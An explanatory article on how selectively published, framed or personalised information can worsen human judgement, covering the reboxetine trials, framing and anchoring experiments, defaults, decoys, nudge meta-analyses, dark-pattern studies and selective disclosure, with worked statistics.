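# How tailored information can degrade human judgement and shift priorities

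## What counts as worse judgement, and how influence is measured

Tailored information is material that someone selects, arranges or writes to have a particular effect on a particular person or group. Advertisements, campaign leaflets, video feeds and chatbot conversations can all be tailored. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and philosophers study whether such material can lead people to make substantially worse decisions or change what they care about, and whether it does so more than ordinary argument does.

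Writers have disagreed sharply for a century about whether persuasion harms the people it reaches. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, recounts that Walter Lippmann in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Anthony Downs and George Stigler later argued the opposite, that campaigns and advertisers leave voters and shoppers better off by making information easier to get. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three findings, each of which can hold without the next: people changed their choice, they changed it for poor reasons, and they ended up worse off.

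### The reboxetine case

Ben Goldacre, a British doctor then working in psychiatry, had a depressed patient whom other drugs had not helped. Before prescribing the antidepressant reboxetine, he read the published trials and found them fair, well designed and strongly favourable. He discussed the evidence with the patient and then wrote the prescription, as he recounts in *The drugs don't work* (The Guardian, 2012).

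Two years before that article, Eyding and colleagues pooled the published and unpublished trials in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010). The 13 trials had 4,098 patients, and the data on 74% of them had not been published. Goldacre counts seven comparisons with a placebo. Only one, in 254 patients, favoured the drug, and it was published in a journal. The other six, with almost ten times as many patients, showed no benefit and were not published. The published data overstated the drug's advantage over placebo by up to 115%.

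The selection almost certainly affected Goldacre's choice, since he prescribed on the basis of the published trials and had no idea the others existed. It is harder to say whether he chose for poor reasons. He appraised the papers as a doctor should, but they were a biased sample. He can be criticised only for selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one sees as if nobody had filtered it, and he had little chance to do better. Richard Smith, reviewing Goldacre's book *Bad Pharma* in 2012, points out that regulators receive trial data in secret and that most drugs then in use were older than the registers of trials.

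Goldacre concludes that, on the balance of all the evidence, he harmed his patient. This is a judgement about expected results. Across the trials, reboxetine did no better than placebo and caused more side effects, but an average cannot show how the drug affected one person, and this patient had already tried other drugs without success. The case therefore gives strong evidence that the information Goldacre saw changed his choice, and good evidence that the choice was a poor one given the expected results, but no direct evidence that the patient did worse because of it.

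### Three senses of "tailored"

The reboxetine literature was tailored in the sense that the published trials were selected from a larger body. Each published trial could be accurate while the set as a whole misled. This selection could mislead Goldacre without anyone knowing anything about him.

In a second sense, information is tailored when it is fitted to a particular person. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how digital records expose individual fears, hopes and money troubles that a sender can then use. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) finds little inherent harm in personalisation, and gives the example of arguing that somebody with a history of burnout should take a break from work. The same kind of personal knowledge also makes fearmongering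 more effective on somebody prone to anxiety.

Material can also be optimised against a model of the person. A computer fits a learner model to records of human choices to predict what a person will choose next. A program then searches for inputs that the model predicts will produce the choice its operator wants. The operator doesn't need to know why those inputs work. The three senses often overlap (a feed can use optimisation to select true stories for one reader), but a study of one is weak evidence about the others.

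### Standards for calling a decision worse

The easiest standard to apply is a known right answer. If people estimate a quantity or judge whether a claim is true, an experimenter can count mistakes with and without the influence. An almost equally clear standard is whether people choose a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. For example, if two insurance policies have identical cover but different premiums, anyone who buys the more expensive one has made a mistake, whatever their tastes. Real choices seldom include a dominated option, so experimenters usually have to add one to the choices they offer.

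Researchers can test judgement without knowing the right answer by checking whether people's choices change when the same facts are worded differently. Robert Noggle cites evidence in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Both phrases report the same fact, so a patient who would accept the operation under one and refuse it under the other is responding to something besides the facts. However, the test cannot show which answer is the mistake, and a framing effect may push someone towards the better option.

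Another way to measure judgement is to compare people's confidence with their accuracy. When someone says they are 90% sure of their answers, nine in ten should be right. If only seven in ten are right, their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 20 percentage points. This comparison can reveal harm that counting right answers would miss. For example, someone who reads ten arguments for a view they already hold might keep the same answer but become more confident in it and stop checking it.

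The most general standard is the person's own goals, but it is also the hardest to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of advice to track calories, which can help one person reach a healthy weight but put an underweight person at risk. It helps to record people's goals before an experiment, because the influence may change those too. Under any of these standards, a bad result alone is weak evidence of bad judgement. Someone who gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing about the child's allergy, has made a reasonable decision even though it ended badly.

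These tests mostly can't show whether a change in priorities is for the worse. Suppose a voter sees accurate crime reports for a month and now gives crime more weight than schools. The voter has made no calculation error and chosen no dominated option. We also can't judge the change against the voter's goals, because these weights are a large part of those goals. Noggle proposed in 1996 that attention falls short of its ideal when a person gives too much of it to something less relevant to the choice at hand. This describes the suspected fault, but applying it requires deciding what is relevant, and voters in an election disagree about that.

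Researchers can get weaker evidence by asking whether the reports taught the voter anything new about crime or only made it come to mind more readily. They can also show the voter how the editor chose the stories and see whether the voter keeps the new priorities. Even a shift produced by emotion may be a correction. Noggle notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. A smoker who takes cancer more seriously afterwards may have been taking it too lightly before.

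### The dispute over manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could, in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Coercion uses incentives nobody could be expected to refuse, such as a threat of violence, and deception plants false beliefs. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, deliberately changes the setting in which people make a choice, to steer them without forcing them. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation falls among these.

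Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover. This separates manipulation from argument and from threats, both of which work in the open. Among nudges, a nutrition label is not manipulative by this definition, but placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works outside the customer's awareness. Some defenders of nudging answer that the food has to go somewhere. Noggle replies by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where bumping into people is unavoidable but nobody may use that as cover for shoving a rival out of the door.

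Some manipulation is plain to see, which is a problem for the hidden-influence view. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. She may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues answer that open guilt-tripping is attempted manipulation that has failed to stay hidden, and that once the target notices the pressure, it becomes one more thing to weigh. This answer fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", since the father got what he wanted by the means he chose.

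Noggle (1996) instead defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* (2012), thinks this is nearly right but too broad, because tempting a person into excessive selfishness also makes them fall short of an ideal and need not be manipulative. She adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the person's own interest. She counts it as manipulation to bake cookies before an open house so that the smell makes buyers keener on the property, but not to set fresh cookies in a bakery window, where the smell is at least evidence about the thing for sale.

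Noggle has since widened his view of manipulation, in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), to cover influence that works by inducing a mistake. He now counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgement as a mistake, so his account includes nagging and emotional blackmail. Critics question whether people who yield to nagging really are acting against their better judgement.

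In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines influence as manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method was not chosen in order to show the person reasons. This covers a politician who offers sound arguments only because they win votes, and a video recommender that optimises for viewing time, whatever its designers intended. The definition is broad, and Klenk concedes that it is still hard to avoid classing all generative AI systems as manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees.

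The accounts require different evidence. Researchers can test for hidden influence by asking people what they noticed. Noggle's view requires a standard of error, which exists for many beliefs but few priorities. Klenk's view requires asking what the sender would have shown if their purpose had been to reveal reasons. The reboxetine record fails that test, whether or not anyone set out to deceive Goldacre. For most experiments, a loose definition based on what the accounts share is enough: influence that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning.

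### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, a distinction that holds up despite most of this dispute. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning while someone is influencing them. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet may lead to an eating disorder. Manipulation can also have a good outcome. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient into taking his heart medicine by flirting with him, and the medicine greatly lowers his risk of another heart attack.

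Klenk and Hancock dispute the claim that manipulation always harms autonomy. They argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to demonstrate a loss of autonomy case by case. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

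### Units of influence

Most experiments measure only whether people moved, and they report the movement in units that are easy to misread.

The simplest unit is the percentage point. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points. An odds ratio compares odds, which are the share of people who did something divided by the share who did not. If 50% did it, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5, which is 60%. If 5% did it, the odds are about 0.053, and the same ratio raises them to about 0.079, or 7.3%. "Fifty per cent higher odds" can therefore mean 10 more people in every 100 or about 2, depending on the starting share.

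The reboxetine review shows the other common trap, which is reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Its odds ratio for remission, compared with rival antidepressants, was 0.80. If 50% of patients on the rival drugs had gone into remission, that ratio would mean 44% did on reboxetine, which is about a ninth fewer, not a fifth. Against placebo the odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.51, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

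For answers on a scale, researchers often report a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. A 5-point shift on a 100-point scale gives d = 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25, and d = 0.5 if it is 10. The same shift in opinion can therefore give a larger d in a study of people who mostly agree. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of d = 0.2 moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile.

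DellaVigna and Gentzkow prefer the persuasion rate, which estimates how many people changed their behaviour out of those who received the message and did not already do what it urged:

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act as the sender wants, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have acted without it. If everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group received the message, a rise from 50% to 54% gives a persuasion rate of 8%, because the message persuaded 4 points out of the 50 who would not otherwise have acted. The adjustments can be large. If a mailing reaches a tenth of the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and raises turnout by one point when 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate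 is 50%.

The next table applies an odds ratio of 1.5 to three starting points, assuming full exposure.

| Share without the message | Share with the message | Rise in percentage points | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 31% |

According to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual formula often overstates the true rate of persuasion. This could happen, for example, if a message mainly reaches people who are less convinced than average, because the formula still divides by the unconvinced share of the whole population, which is smaller than the unconvinced share of the people reached.

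A high persuasion rate doesn't show that a message was dishonest. In an experiment in the 1920s, Harold Gosnell sent people a card reminding them to register to vote. Of those who got the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who didn't. The card was about as honest as a message can be, and its persuasion rate was 13.4%.

### What the control group saw

Each of these numbers depends on what the control group, the group used for comparison, receives. In an invented example, 50% of people favour a policy with no message, 54% after a leaflet supporting it, 58% after talking to a chatbot that argues for it, and 46% after a leaflet opposing it. The chatbot's effect is 8 percentage points compared with no message, 4 compared with the supporting leaflet and 12 compared with the opposing one. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave the control group one-sided information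 cards, so the comparison measures what conversation added to one-sided reading and leaves out the effect of the one-sided information itself.

Leakage also distorts the result. If half the control group finds the chatbot on its own, support in that group rises to 54% and the measured gap shrinks to 4 points. An analyst who ignores the leakage computes a persuasion rate of 8.7%, instead of the 16% that the full formula gives with the correct exposure figures and a baseline of 50%.

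The right comparison depends on the question. To test whether selective publication worsened Goldacre's decision, researchers would compare doctors who read only the published trials with doctors who read all of them. A comparison with doctors who read none would show that the published trials encouraged prescribing, but favourable evidence would do that even if it were complete.

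## Changing how a choice is presented

A sender can influence a choice without adding or withholding facts, by changing the wording, the order of the options, a number shown beside them, or what happens if the person does nothing. The simplest case is the framing effect, where only the wording changes.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), reports the best-known framing experiment. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

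| Group | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording, 152 people | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| "Die" wording, 155 people | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Yet support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower under the second wording. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have taken the sure option under the first wording and gambled under the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

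Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither answer is a mistake in itself. Another problem in the same article gives better evidence of bad decisions. In it, 150 students made two choices side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens.

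When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one. Presenting the decisions separately had therefore led most students to choose the dominated combination. A version with real payoffs gave similar results.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Going from $10 to $20 feels like a bigger improvement than going from $110 to $120. The word "saved" leads readers to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while the word "die" leads them to start from no deaths and see each death as a loss.

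For an option with one outcome $x$ that differs from the reference point, and a probability $p$ of getting it, the theory gives the value

$$V = \pi(p)\,v(x)$$

where $v$ is the value function and $\pi$ is a decision weight, which is roughly how much the probability counts in the person's mind. The 1981 article describes only the shape of $v$, but in 1992 the two authors fitted a formula to people's choices between money gambles:

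$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

Applying this to lives is only an illustration, but it shows how the preference reverses. We first assume that the decision weights equal the probabilities.

- Saving 200 for certain is worth $200^{0.88} \approx 106$.
- A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 600^{0.88} \approx 93$, so the sure option wins.
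- Losing 400 for certain is worth $-2.25 \times 400^{0.88} \approx -439$.
- A two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-2.25) \times 600^{0.88} \approx -418$, which is less bad, so the gamble wins.

If $v$ were a straight line, the two options in each pair would tie, so the reversal comes from the curvature of $v$. The factor of 2.25, which makes losses weigh more than gains, multiplies both options in the second pair and so doesn't affect which one has the higher value. Decision weights strengthen the effect. In the 1992 estimates, a two-thirds chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.56, which raises the gamble's value from −418 to about −353, while the weight on a one-third chance of a gain stays close to one-third.

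The weights also help explain why people pay extra for certainty. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when researchers described it as fully effective against one of two equally likely strains than as effective in half of cases. An insurer can do the same by advertising complete protection against fire without mentioning floods.

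### Whether a frame carries information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), object that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give the listener different information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and listeners infer this from the wording. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting that the operation is a good one. A patient who finds this reassuring is making a sensible inference from how surgeons usually talk.

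A related objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open. David Mandel found in 2014 that many people read the phrase as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". However, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added "exactly" to both versions and still found the effect, so this reading probably explains only part of it.

These objections are right that a framing effect is weak evidence of irrationality. They explain the paired money gambles less well, because the students saw every probability and payoff and most still chose a dominated combination. A sensible inference can also be exploited. If an advertiser tests two wordings and keeps the one that sells more, the wording no longer depends on whether the product is good, but customers still read it as though it did. The objections shift the blame from the listener to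 the sender, but the listener may still make a worse choice.

### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. One explanation is that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Another is that the comparison makes them think of reasons why the true figure might be near the anchor, and those reasons stay in mind when they estimate. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a book chapter by the designer Harry Brignull, points out that shops use anchoring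 when they print an inflated "was" price next to the real one.

Anchoring has replicated unusually well. In the first Many Labs project (2014), 36 research groups ran the same 13 experiments on more than 6,300 people. Anchoring appeared on all four questions that tested it, and the effects were larger than in the original study. The disease problem also replicated, but its standardised effect was roughly 0.6, about half the original 1.13. Many Labs 2 (2018) reproduced only about half of its 28 findings, including another framing problem from the 1981 article. The anchors in the first project were true hints, though, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 people. Participants had some reason to use them, so those large effects overstate the influence of a plainly irrelevant number.

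The way a choice is presented can sway experts too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) sent students and estate agents to value the same house, and varied the listing price in their information packs. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), raising the listing price by $10,000 raised the agents' valuations by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that the students admitted the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it. A listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so the agents weren't clearly wrong to use it. Their denial is more worrying, because people who don't think a number has influenced them have no reason to correct for it.

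In a cleaner test, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before deciding on a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 9 gave an average of eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a 3. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) found a similar effect among American federal judges. All the judges read about a badly injured plaintiff, but some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, which was obviously false. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the rest.

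In 2015, Rachlinski and colleagues found anchoring in further groups of judges, using new experiments with different cases rather than exact repeats of the dice study. The studies of experts are far smaller than Many Labs and use imaginary cases, so they give good evidence that experts anchor but only a rough idea of how much. Requarth suspects that an AI system's first framing can influence a scientist in much the same way, even when the scientist rejects every specific suggestion.

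### Defaults, order and decoys

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donation across Europe in 2003. In countries where people had to sign up as donors, consent rates ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. In countries that presumed consent unless people opted out, rates ranged from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria.

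Those figures overstate what defaults achieve. The countries differ in other ways, and Deceptive Design notes Richard Thaler's finding that hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, so presumed consent often has little effect. A randomised trial by Chile's consumer agency provides better evidence. The agency showed cookie consent screens to more than 70,000 people, and setting the default to "no tracking" raised the share who rejected tracking by 86 percentage points.

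A default can work because people don't notice the choice, because changing it takes effort, or because they take it as a recommendation. Whether it makes their decisions worse depends on which option is the default. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 42% agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. If the choice without a default best reflects what people want, the opt-in default distorted their decisions far more than the opt-out default, which barely changed them.

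The order of a list has the most effect on people who don't know or care much about the options. Many of them read from the top and stop at the first acceptable one. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant (2013) studied local elections in California, where ballot order is close to random, and found that the candidate listed first won 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The order doesn't change most people's votes, but it changes enough of them to decide some elections.

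A decoy is an option that hardly anyone wants, which a seller adds to make another option look better. Dan Ariely offered 100 students a subscription to the *Economist*, either online for $59 or in print and online for $125, and 32 chose print and online. Another 100 students saw the same offers plus a third, print alone for $125. Nobody chose print alone, but 84 chose print and online. Print alone is clearly worse than print and online at the same price, and this easy comparison seems to give people a reason to prefer the combined subscription. However, the students weren't spending their own money. Shane Frederick and colleagues (2014) ran dozens of decoy experiments and found that the effect largely disappears when people see or taste the products instead of comparing numbers in a table, so decoys are a bigger danger on a pricing page than in a shop.

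### The dispute over average size

All these examples are famous partly because their effects are large. Nudge research is the best place to look for typical effects because it includes hundreds of trials, but publication bias makes their results hard to combine. Publication bias occurs when studies with striking results are published more often than studies without them, because journals reject the less striking studies or researchers never write them up.

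Publishing only statistically significant results exaggerates effects, and the exaggeration is much worse when studies are small. Suppose a reminder letter raises take-up by 1.5 percentage points. With about 500 people in each group, chance will typically move the result by 3 points in either direction, so a result must reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of such studies will reach that threshold. If journals publish only those studies, the published average will be about 7.2 points, nearly five times the true effect, even if every study is conducted honestly.

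Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average standardised effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Their test showed moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They combined several models of how it could have arisen, giving most weight to those that fitted the data best, and the average effect fell to 0.04. In their main test, the evidence for and against an overall effect was almost evenly balanced, so the title does not mean that nudges have been shown to do nothing. The effects also varied a good deal between studies, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges might work.

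In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided much of the problem by getting the complete records of two American "nudge units", offices that test nudges for government agencies. These units mostly send letters and emails, such as reminders to renew a savings plan.

| | Trials in academic journals | Nudge unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | over 23 million |
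| Typical size of a treated group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average rise | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Persuasion rate, assuming full exposure | 12% | 1.7% |

In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos attributed the whole gap to publication bias and small samples. In the version published in 2022, they attributed about 70% of it to those causes and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since the academic ones more often involved meeting people face to face. Even the 1.4 points may be slightly too high, because a complete list of trials stops anyone from hiding a whole trial but not from choosing which results to emphasise. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found patterns consistent with the units under-reporting nudges that backfired, though they call this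 evidence only suggestive.

The near-zero average is also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that it depends on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. In the studies that Mertens et al. collected, 91% of the effects are positive. If many effects are just above zero, the models imply a matching set of negative effects that nobody published. Those effects may exist, but it is also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. We can't tell from the published data which is true. Using a method that looks only at the positive results, the Replication Index analysis estimates their average effect at 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). This average doesn't predict how well a new nudge will work, because nobody knows beforehand whether its effect will be positive.

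Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject averaging the effects. They looked up the extreme studies in the collection. The largest food effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served some customers bigger portions of pasta, and those customers ate more pasta. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them it hadn't involved a nudge. The most negative effect came from a menu that put the vegetarian dishes in their own section, and a restaurant owner would learn nothing from the average of the two.

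Hu and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2025 by pooling 14 earlier meta-analyses. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that they found an average effect of 0.27, which one correction left almost unchanged and another cut to 0.004. More pooling is unlikely to help much when the result depends so heavily on which correction is used.

The spread of effects matters more than the average for whether presentation can harm judgement, because a company can try twenty versions of a page and keep the most effective one. The government figures also omit defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos excluded from their main comparison and say tend to have larger effects. However, *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that the effect of a nudge depends on whether people already wanted the option. This would make nudges better at getting people to do what they had been putting off than at selling them something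 they don't want.

### Screens that sell a poor deal

Manipulative interface design, often called "dark patterns", is a harder test, because the designer wants people to accept something they would otherwise refuse. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested it in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They gave nearly 2,000 American adults a privacy survey, then told them that their answers showed a high risk of identity theft and that they had been enrolled in a protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee. Participants could accept or decline it, and the researchers randomly varied how the screens presented that choice.

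The control group saw two plain buttons, "accept" and "decline". In the mild version, "accept and continue (recommended)" was already selected, and people who wanted to decline had to click a button marked "other options", say that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added several screens warning about identity theft, each with a countdown before people could move on, and ended with a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

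| Screens | Signed up | Rise over control | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain buttons | 11.3% | | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 16% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 35% |

Some people gave up partway through the aggressive version. Counting them as refusals lowers its sign-up rate to about 37%, still more than three times the control group's rate.

Luguri and Strahilevitz quoted some participants $8.99 a month and others $38.99, and the price made no clear difference to how many signed up. This is the best evidence that people accepted for poor reasons, because anyone weighing the plan against its cost should have been less willing to accept at four times the price. In a second experiment the researchers tested tactics separately, and the most effective included hiding the cost in small print, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse. The first two work largely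 because people don't know what they are agreeing to, so many of the extra sign-ups probably didn't reflect a change of mind.

The evidence that people ended up worse off is weaker. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that participants thought their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the experiment afterwards. Real customers might have cancelled during the free months, or forgotten to. Complaints wouldn't reveal the damage either. CBS News reports that the aggressive screens made people angrier only if they declined the plan. Those who signed up weren't noticeably annoyed, and many didn't realise they had bought anything.

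## Choosing which true facts a person sees

Wording, anchors and defaults can influence someone even when they have the relevant facts. A sender can also choose which facts a person sees, as happened with the reboxetine trials, and so mislead a careful reader without saying anything false.

### A filter on small trials

Suppose a treatment helps 60% of patients. Many hospitals test it on ten patients each, and a rival company passes on only the trials in which five or fewer patients got better. Chance alone produces plenty of these. The probability that exactly $k$ of ten patients improve is

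$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}$$

and the terms from $k=0$ to $k=5$ add up to 36.7%. Out of 100 trials, then, the company can pass on about 37, all of them genuine. On average 4.36 of the ten patients in these trials improved, so a reader who pools them and ignores the filter concludes that the treatment helps about 44% of patients. If the usual treatment helps half, this reader picks the worse one. More evidence of the same kind makes things worse, because a thousand filtered trials give the same 44% with more confidence.

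A reader who knows how the trials were selected can estimate the true rate much better, because that rate affects both how many trials they see and what those trials show.

| True success rate | Share of trials passed on | Average success rate in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 35% |
| 50% | 62% | 40% |
| 60% | 37% | 44% |
| 70% | 15% | 46% |
| 80% | 3% | 48% |

If the reader knows that 100 trials took place and only 37 arrived, they can infer from that count alone that the success rate is near 60%. About 76 would have arrived if the true rate were 44%. A reader who doesn't know how many trials took place can still estimate the rate from the last column, where a visible average of 44% corresponds to a true rate of 60%. This method is less precise because the visible average barely changes as the true rate rises, so 37 filtered trials give about as precise an estimate as 11 unfiltered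 ones would. Both corrections also require the reader to know the cut-off, which a company that filters evidence has no reason to disclose.

### Why silence should give the sender away

In some settings, people can use a sender's motives to work out how the sender chose which facts to share. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this in 1981, for senders who must tell the truth but may leave things out.

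In a simple example, each seller knows their product's quality, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. The remaining qualities, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also gain by disclosing. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, and buyers can infer that silence means a 1. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, laws requiring sellers to reveal bad news would be unnecessary.

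Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has the information and can easily prove it. It fails if some sellers are silent because they don't have the information. Goldacre faced this problem with reboxetine, because a doctor reading journals can't tell a hidden trial from one that nobody ran. Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough of silence, and sellers to expect them to be.

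Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this idea in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Unravelling stopped partway. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were too trusting when senders disclosed nothing. The senders seem to have understood this, since they predicted receivers' reactions correctly on average and the amount they withheld closely followed their predictions. In the example above, if buyers treat silence as worth 2.5, sellers with a 1 or a 2 profit by keeping quiet, and buyers overpay them by 1 on average.

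The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, so experience may teach people to interpret silence correctly. That would help someone who buys the same kind of product every week more than someone choosing a surgeon once. A column on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, urged policymakers to help customers understand what silence means.

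### When missing evidence does not come to mind

Receivers in a disclosure game have to guess how a sender thinks. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed the guesswork by using a computer as the sender and telling participants the rule it followed.

The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only when necessary to reach three. Participants had to correctly answer questions about how this worked before they could start.

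In one task the first number was 150, and people who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each was 70, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6} = 110$$

However, the four visible numbers average 130. For a control group of 38 people, the computer showed two 70s in place of the missing numbers, and their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers had the same information, but their average answer was 119.4.

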